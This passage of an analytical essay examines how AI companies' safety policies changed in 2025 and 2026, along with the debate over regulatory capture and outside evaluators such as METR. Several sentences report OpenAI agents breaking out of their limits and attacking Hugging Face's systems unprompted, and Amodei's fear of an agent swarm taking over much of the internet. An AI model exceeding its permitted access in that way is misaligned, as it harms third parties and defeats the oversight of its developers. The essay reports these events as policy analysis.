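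The mood in Washington changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved very good at finding software flaws. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump calls off AI executive order* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting in April to warn the heads of Wall Street banks about the model. Officials then drafted an order under which developers would voluntarily give the government their strongest models 14 to 90 days before release. Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May, hours before the ceremony, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

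Trump signed a version of the executive order twelve days later. It asks companies for up to 30 days to assess a model before release, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). The review is voluntary and concerns national security risks, according to *Trump's new AI executive order* (Williams, 2026).

Federal rules therefore seemed least likely between January 2025 and April 2026. Companies' actions in those fifteen months are the best evidence for the test. Their later decisions are harder to interpret because the government was paying attention again by then.

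### Safeguards that companies added

| Date | Company | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Added a threshold for models that help state weapons programmes | Stronger |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Stopped tracking persuasion, nuclear and radiological risks | Weaker |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | Excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard | Weaker |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic | Released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 | Stronger |
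| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI | Treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology and chemistry | Stronger |
| August 2025 | Google | Took extra precautions with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Stronger |
| August 2025 | xAI | Described filters for biological and chemical weapons | Stronger |
| September 2025 | Google | Added a threshold for harmful manipulation | Stronger |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Gave up its general pledge to pause | Weaker |
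| August 2026 | OpenAI | Paused some training over cyber risks | Stronger |

Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards on the day the House passed its ban on state AI laws. Software reads each message and answer in real time and blocks a narrow class of material about CBRN weapons, so most users would notice no difference. In *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic explained that it was trying to stop long exchanges that take someone through making a weapon, and to catch general-purpose tricks for getting past the filters, rather than to withhold common single facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. The filters sometimes block legitimate questions, and Anthropic exempts some trusted users from them.

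ASL-3 also protects the model's weights from theft, with more than 100 security controls. Two people must approve access to the weights, for example, and Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and an intruder can send out only one megabyte per second without setting off an alarm. Copying them would take about 23 days, which gives the company time to notice. (These numbers are invented.)

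OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code by itself. The *ChatGPT agent system card* says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was treating it as "High" as a precaution. According to OpenAI's list of safeguards, quoted in the LessWrong post *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, the company trained the model to refuse dangerous dual-use requests, ran automatic monitors on every conversation, and set up a procedure for dealing with people who broke the rules. OpenAI applied the same rating to the reasoning version of GPT-5.

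In August 2025, Google similarly reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for CBRN uplift, below the threshold itself, and took extra precautions. In September it added the manipulation threshold, which covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, a day after an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler on Musk's social network. The report that xAI published in August described narrow filters against help with biological and chemical weapons. A company that had failed to control offensive text therefore had weapons filters within weeks, which suggests that by 2025 such filters had become something a frontier developer was expected to have, whatever its attitude to other harms.

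Meta did the least, announcing no step in 2025 comparable to Anthropic's or OpenAI's. It released the weights of its Llama 4 models that April after testing whether they could help with weapons and cyberattacks, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its refusals. Meta's models were generally weaker than its rivals', so it had less reason to act under its own framework.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic gave up

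OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), revised on 15 April, said the company would closely track a danger only if it met five criteria. Four were close to Meta's, and the fifth was that OpenAI could measure the danger. The framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A footnote credits Meta's framework with informing the criteria, although Meta's executives had dismissed fears of extinction.

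Biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement met the criteria. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not, and moved it to its ordinary product rules, which restrict using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying. It made nuclear and radiological weapons a subject for further research, arguing that the expertise needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified and that a bomb-maker would still need fissile material and specialised equipment.

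Other changes loosened the rules more generally. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular purpose). The exemption applies only if the original model had not reached "High" and OpenAI has no reason to expect a significant jump in ability. Adler was still happy overall to see the update.

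In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI also allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection. It promised to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. In its changelog, Anthropic reasoned that an attacker was more likely to get dangerous help by defeating the filters than by stealing the model, and that few employees could steal it. That may be right, but the date suggests that the company also narrowed the standard to one it could meet before the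 release.

Its larger retreat came on 24 February 2026. Under the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The new version promises a delay in only two situations, both involving models powerful enough to speed up AI research dramatically:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained.
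- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own safeguards are as good.

If one careless rival is close behind, neither situation applies and Anthropic has promised no delay. A pause would also hurt Anthropic's competitive position most in this case. According to its policy updates page, the company added in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, but this does not commit it to pausing.

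Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its biology tests had become ambiguous, because its models passed most quick tests but laboratory studies had not settled how dangerous the models were. Second, no single company could provide the strongest safeguards, such as protecting weights from the best-equipped states. Third, Anthropic cited "an anti-regulatory political climate". It had hoped its thresholds would persuade governments to act, but federal action had been slow.

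This is the clearest documented link between Washington's change of direction and a weaker company policy. It fits the barriers version, since a strategic company gains less from promising to pause if no law will bind its rivals. It also fits a sincere fear of catastrophe, since, as Anthropic argued, the world may be no safer if a cautious company stops and a careless one continues. However, Anthropic gave up the pledge before it had faced that situation.

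Holden Karnofsky, who had sat on OpenAI's board for Open Philanthropy and by then worked at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. His defense complicates the prediction that safeguards last as long as people from the safety movement stay, because one of the movement's most influential figures was arguing for dropping a commitment.

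### Why biology and cyber stayed

The simplest explanation for which risks OpenAI kept is the one the company gave. An engineered pathogen could kill thousands of people quickly, while manipulation does gradual damage that is hard to measure. The treatment of nuclear weapons supports this explanation, because a company that merely wanted a frightening list would have kept them. OpenAI instead asked where a model's help would remove a real obstacle, much as the pseudonymous LessWrong critic had demanded for biology in 2023.

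The change also suited OpenAI. Persuasion was the only category in which its advisers had rated GPT-4o above low risk, and a "high" score would have blocked a release. Unlike filters for pathogens, limits on persuasion would also affect ordinary uses such as advertising and campaigning.

Politics may have mattered too. Republican leaders had long treated work against misinformation as censorship, and Vance repeated the complaint in Paris. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the federal standards agency to remove misinformation from its guidance on AI risk, but kept weapons and cyberattacks as subjects for government testing. A company hoping to please the administration would have made roughly the choices OpenAI made in April. But that motive would not explain why OpenAI dropped nuclear weapons, which the plan still listed, or why Google added manipulation to its framework two months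 after the plan came out.

Anthropic's 2026 weapons thresholds also cover only chemical and biological weapons, although the company promised to maintain its ASL-3 filters, which it had built for all four CBRN hazards. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic had moved them to a list for further study in October 2024, before the election, so Washington's turn against AI regulation cannot explain the move. Even so, in April 2026 the company released Mythos only to selected partners. The model's measured ability seems to have mattered more in that decision than the written policy.

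OpenAI's cyber category had more effect. In August 2026, when its Astra model was possibly at the "Critical" level, the company paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold and began rewriting its framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. After confirming the rating, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that the model required stronger safeguards. These steps were a greater burden on OpenAI than a filter is. But they came after Trump's June order and after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, so OpenAI was under several kinds of pressure.

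### Other reasons to keep the safeguards

Washington still worried about weapons after it turned against AI regulation. In May 2025 Trump signed an order restricting dangerous research on pathogens. The Action Plan asked government testers to work with developers on CBRN and cyber risks, and told federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. The plan came out two months after Anthropic activated ASL-3 and six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, so it did not cause either decision. But both companies could already see that guarding against pathogens would not offend the administration. This period would have been a much harder test of their commitment to safeguards if officials had attacked biosecurity as they attacked work on misinformation.

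Companies also had to consider European rules. The European Union published its code of practice in July 2025, and the duties behind it took effect on 2 August. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to sign the code. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and published its report on weapons filters within weeks. Google introduced its manipulation threshold two months after the code named manipulation as one of four main risks. Meta refused to sign, although the AI Act still applied to it, and changed least. This suggests that European rules influenced the later adopters. The rules explain Anthropic's decision less well, because it had promised ASL-3 safeguards in September 2023.

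American state laws came later still. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so it could help keep safeguards in place but cannot have prompted those of 2025. It also didn't prevent Anthropic's retreat, because it lets developers set their own thresholds. Anthropic now meets its legal duties through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which leaves it free to rewrite its voluntary policy.

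Improvement in the models is the most serious confounder. Both companies switched on their safeguards when they could no longer rule out that a model had reached a threshold they had set earlier. If models had stopped improving in January 2025, a company that cared only about federal rules and one that feared catastrophe might both have done nothing, and nobody could have told them apart. Because models improved while the politics changed, the safeguards could have grown for technical reasons even as interest in federal rules faded.

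Customers and insurers probably mattered less. A bank or hospital may prefer a supplier that looks careful, and the filters did not drive business away. According to the mattsbiodefense newsletter, Anthropic's finance chief said in May 2026 that business customers had increased their spending fivefold in a year. Customers can also oppose safeguards. In February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after Anthropic refused to lift its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several insurers wanted to exclude AI claims from business policies, but they were mostly concerned about errors by ordinary chatbots. There is no public evidence that any insurer asked for biology filters.

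A company with a long-term regulatory strategy might also have kept its safeguards because it expected federal rules to return. The June 2026 order shows that this would have been a reasonable expectation. Filters take months to build, and a company that had removed them would have looked careless when officials became interested again.

### How far the test separates the accounts

Invented numbers can illustrate how much these confounders matter. Suppose a company that sincerely feared misuse had an 80% chance of switching on its safeguards in 2025, and a company that only wanted federal rules to burden its rivals had a 20% chance. The evidence would then favour sincerity by 4 to 1, and someone who had thought sincerity 50% likely would move to 80%. If European law, the administration's interest in biosecurity and the fear of a scandal raised the second company's chance to 60%, the ratio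 would fall to 4 to 3, and the same person would move only to about 57%.

This evidence counts mildly against the barriers version. It counts more strongly against the narrow claim that federal licensing was the companies' main reason for guarding against biological misuse, because Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards when licences were least likely. But licences had never been close. Biden's order did not create any, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047 before the election, so a company that wanted licences for strategic reasons had already lost much of its hope of getting them before Trump took office.

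Cost is more informative than the dates. Anthropic wrote that it had implemented ASL-3 at reasonable cost, and in 2026 it promised to maintain or improve those protections, although in 2025 it had reserved the right to remove them if Opus 4 did not need them. But it gave up its open-ended promise to pause. Any company under commercial pressure might keep a cheap safeguard and drop an expensive promise, however sincere its founders were. Safety-movement influence can explain why Anthropic made such a promise, but it less easily explains why the promise did not last, unless one accepts Anthropic's argument that pausing alone would have done no good.

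The capability account best explains the order of events. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each acted when a model came near a threshold, regardless of their ties to the safety movement, while Meta, whose models were weaker, did not. But this account depends on the thresholds already existing, and people from the safety movement had helped write the first ones.

A dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team may eventually provide a better test of whether safeguards depend on particular people. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). If the Financial Times is right, OpenAI paused training and gave Astra its highest risk rating within weeks of disbanding the team it had created to assess such risks.

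## October 2025 to December 2026: calls for limits and the charge of regulatory capture

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

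Sacks was answering Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had just posted an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". Clark compared modern AI systems to creatures that their makers do not fully understand, and said he was afraid of them as well as hopeful.

Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic had backed California's SB 53 only because Congress had done nothing, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He also said that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help the whole industry. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy* reports that Amodei said SB 53 was written to affect only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

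This is a good answer on SB 53 itself, but Sacks was complaining about state laws in general. Many different state laws could cost a small company more than one national law, and Anthropic had opposed the proposed ban on such laws.

The dispute resumed in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker criticised Amodei on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. As Kahn (2026) recounts in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the largest developers and favour smaller ones. Sacks then compared an AI regulator to the state offices that license American drivers, with models waiting in long queues for approval. Kahn granted that big companies comply more cheaply, as restaurant chains do with food-safety rules, but pointed out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

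### What the companies asked for

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter about the pace of AI development. A slowdown could reduce the value of any shares they held, so the safety movement's influence explains the letter better than a company's lobbying plan does. The letter also pressured executives who needed to keep those employees.

Amodei linked to the letter's website in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which he published on 12 September. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about control.

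These dangers are closer to the safety movement's original fear of machines beyond human control than to the bioweapons he had put first in 2023. The capability account explains why he raised them when he did.

His plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic promised to do this at once and wanted governments to require it of its rivals. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement with China. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support. Trump rejected a slowdown.

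On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which included outside evaluation. The accord was voluntary, so it could not keep new competitors out of the market or make the signatories keep their commitments.

Meanwhile, Anthropic was showing congressional offices a draft bill. Politico revealed it on 16 October, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises the terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of disaster from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Disaster meant over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. Only the Commerce Department could seek a block, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The bill would also override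 some state rules.

Critics of this draft thought it too light, although Sacks had accused Anthropic of wanting rules that were too heavy. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that under the draft the government could do nothing about a model likely to kill a few people, or about AI-powered fraud. It also reported that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill.

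Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer widely read in the safety movement, rejected Anthropic's draft bill in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying. Cimino said the draft left child protection, whistleblower laws and common-law liability to the states, and promised to make the states' role clearer.

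Amodei asked for much more on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) names five principles for a federal law, and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), though hostile, summarises them in detail:

- Developers would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block dangerous ones.
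- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
- An agency would block models that passed set capability thresholds without matching safeguards, even if they posed no imminent danger.

The last principle drops the draft's requirement of imminent harm. Amodei also wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wrote that regulation should not weaken existing liability and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. This counts against the diversion version of the regulatory-strategy account, because he was asking for catastrophic-risk rules without seeking immunity in return. But he would keep liability based on fault, as it mostly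 is under existing law.

A few hours later, Altman and Brockman published their own statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how far AI could surpass people and requiring proof of sufficient safeguards before developers passed each capability threshold. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so lower is better.

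They did not ask Congress for anything. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the statement relies on agreement among companies, with no named verifier and no penalty. It adds that OpenAI computes its perplexity figures on internal code, which outsiders cannot check. Such an agreement would suit a company that wanted credit for caution without enforceable rules, although OpenAI had also paused its own work.

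| Proposal | Who would have to comply | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | The six signatories, voluntarily | Nobody |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Only the largest developers | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Amodei's outline, 30 November 2026 | Frontier companies | A qualified agency |
| OpenAI's statement, 30 November 2026 | Frontier developers, by agreement | Not stated |

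### The case for capture, and who would be exempt

Critics have a reasonable economic argument, because testing, audits and security cost roughly the same whether a company is large or small. If they cost $50 million a year (an invented figure), Anthropic would pay less than 0.1% of its revenue, which was running at about $65 billion a year in the summer of 2026. A company with revenue of $500 million would pay 10%.

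Anthropic replies that the rules would cost small companies nothing. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the June 2026 framework behind Anthropic's draft would cover only developers that train very large models and have either AI revenue above $500 million a year or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. A start-up that builds products on someone else's model would be exempt, but a newcomer that had raised billions to compete with Anthropic would be covered even before it had sold anything.

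That newcomer is the rival Anthropic has most reason to fear. But $50 million is at most 5% of a research budget above $1 billion, so the rules would be a small obstacle compared with the cost of competing. An economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed made the same point in 2024.

The thresholds are also in dispute. Hot Air published a claim, without a source, that Anthropic's sample bill defines frontier models as those trained with 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in the California and New York laws and about 1% of what the strongest models now use. If the claim is right, many more models would count as "frontier" under the bill, but their developers would still be exempt if the revenue and spending test also applied. Without that test, the capture argument would be much stronger.

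The second step of the September plan might violate antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. An agreement to improve models more slowly might count as such a limit. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". The obvious form of support is an antitrust exemption, which would let the leading companies slow down together without fear of losing ground to one another. Smaller rivals could then gain time to catch up, unless the leading companies also agreed on standards that newcomers found hard to meet.

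The waiting period is harder to explain as a barrier to competitors. Anthropic's voluntary version applies only to a new model that advances the frontier, so a company catching up with the leader might not have to wait. If Congress used the same definition, the rule would burden the leaders most.

Export controls fit the barriers version best. Amodei wants to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cut off China's remote access to data centres. This would hurt Chinese developers and chip-makers such as Nvidia, while Anthropic would lose little. But American security officials wanted these controls for their own reasons, and Amodei has openly supported them for years.

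Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Some readers took the September essay as marketing for the sale. That could explain its timing, but the much more demanding November essay came 11 days after the company had raised the money. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, points to January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress and a federal law becomes more likely. The barriers version predicts that warnings will grow at such a time, but a sincere company would also speak up when lawmakers might listen.

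### Who pays the evaluators

Amodei's September essay named one possible evaluator, METR, a non-profit that began as ARC Evals and helped shape the companies' first safety frameworks. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal systems. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic may ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data.

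Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) lists the grounds for suspicion. METR has employed people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and several of its main funders are linked to effective altruism. METR says it takes no money from the companies it evaluates or their employees, but the companies give it large amounts of free model use. In August it announced that it had raised $71 million in six months.

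Newsletter writer Kevin Bass went further in a post that drew nearly 5 million views. Dustin Moskovitz, an early Anthropic investor, moved his shares into a non-profit, and Bass argues that their rising value helps fund METR through Moskovitz's philanthropy. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* relays this claim without verifying it. Forbes put the donated stake at no more than 0.8% of the company, which would be worth about $12 billion at the listing valuation.

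Moskovitz replied that the shares bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, said the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. If a foundation with a large stake in Anthropic does help to fund METR, which evaluates the company, there is still a conflict of interest. That is a reason to check METR's work, but nobody has shown that its conclusions were biased.

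METR's history makes it implausible that Anthropic created it. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. She told TIME, for *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* (2024), that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and left in 2022 partly because she thought a neutral third party should test models. METR's funding rules are also stricter than those in Anthropic's draft bill, which would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

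Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, and SecureBio, which wrote the virology test, is in the lowest. SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish results. If that tier became the legal standard, companies could hide unwelcome findings.

### What the companies gave up

Companies give up little by issuing warnings, so their sacrifices are better evidence of their motives. The strength of that evidence depends on how much a company gave up, whether its rivals had to do the same, and whether outsiders can verify the sacrifice.

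| Act in autumn 2026 | Known cost | Binding on rivals? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November to January | At least six weeks | No | Partly, through METR |
| Anthropic planned a wait before new models help to build later ones | 14 days | No | Partly, through METR |
| Anthropic moved technical staff to safety and security | Dozens moved, more than 100 to follow | No | Only from the company's figures |
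| Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models | Lost sales, no figure | No | Yes, but not the reason |
| OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | "Real competitive cost", no figure | No | Hardly |
| OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Lost sales, no figure | No | Yes, but not the reason |

In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei argues that a six-week training delay is substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By his figures, the delay would use up between 12% and 23% of the lead over China. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a six-week delay would lose it about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would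 have in 2025.

Several things limited the cost of the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and will recover part of the lost time. Anthropic had released two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, earlier in November, so it had new products to sell. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors did not see the delay as a disaster, though one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence.

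Amodei's essay describes another benefit of caution. When recruits say they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". If he is right, a reputation for safety attracts scarce engineers, which partly offsets what a company visibly sacrifices for safety.

Anthropic's 14-day delay did not force rivals to slow down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This counts against the barriers version, which predicts a heavier burden on competitors. A defender of that version could say Anthropic accepted a short delay to win a law that would bind everyone. The delay looks like that kind of gesture, since it is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei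 wants Congress to impose.

Outsiders cannot easily confirm that a delay was a choice. One critic on X suggested that Anthropic had missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint. The company says that no safety incident caused it, but only people who saw the original plan can rule out an ordinary engineering problem. METR's staff may be able to, but Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that six people can keep up. He told Global Security Mag that they would see only a small part of the company's work (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Mowshowitz also thinks the access falls short of what Amodei promised.

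OpenAI may have sacrificed more than Anthropic, because it stopped work on its best models and shelved a product. But it did so after incidents in which its agents broke out of their limits. Any company might pause after that to protect its customers and avoid lawsuits, so the pause is weak evidence of its founders' beliefs. Anthropic's delay is somewhat better evidence of conviction because no incident triggered it. It would be stronger evidence if Amodei had not announced it in an essay asking Congress to regulate his rivals.

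The figures also do not show how much computing power either company moved to safety. A company could move a hundred engineers and still use nearly all its chips to build stronger models.

### The safety movement as the means of capture

Some critics now combine the two explanations, safety-movement influence and regulatory strategy. Hot Air argues that the safety movement's evaluators, funders and advocates are so closely tied to Anthropic that outside auditing would let Amodei's associates control the industry. In Blaze Media, Wilcox (2026) describes funded journalism, think tanks and Anthropic's early backers as parts of one campaign to shape the rules in the company's favour.

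The strong version of the charge doesn't fit the chronology. The movement's funders, forums and research groups existed years before Anthropic, and its largest donor gave $30 million to OpenAI first. The weaker version, which doesn't require anyone to have planned the outcome, is more plausible. People who sincerely feared AI built a small profession of evaluators, and a company founded by people from the same circle could now profit if the law made the evaluators' services compulsory.

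Evidence for the strong version would include messages in which Anthropic's executives directed grants or told evaluators what to conclude, a law that licensed only evaluators with ties to the company, or a pattern of METR treating Anthropic more gently than a rival that behaved the same way. No such messages are public, and the draft bill would let evaluators register with the Commerce Department.

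Another test is how the movement behaves when its aims conflict with Anthropic's interests, and there is some evidence on this. Mowshowitz attacked the company's draft bill as too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that safety experts said the November proposals would not stop the most dangerous advances, while Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban superintelligent AI altogether. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September and warned of catastrophe. Wilcox finds it suspicious that a communications firm was seeking interviews for Coxon the next day. This shows that someone organised publicity for the warning, but not that Anthropic did.

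If Anthropic were using the safety movement for its own ends, one would expect the movement's members to defend the company's bill and keep quiet about stricter ones. Embedded evaluators could provide a better test. OpenAI has promised to admit them too, and if METR worked inside both companies, readers could compare how it reported similar failures at each.
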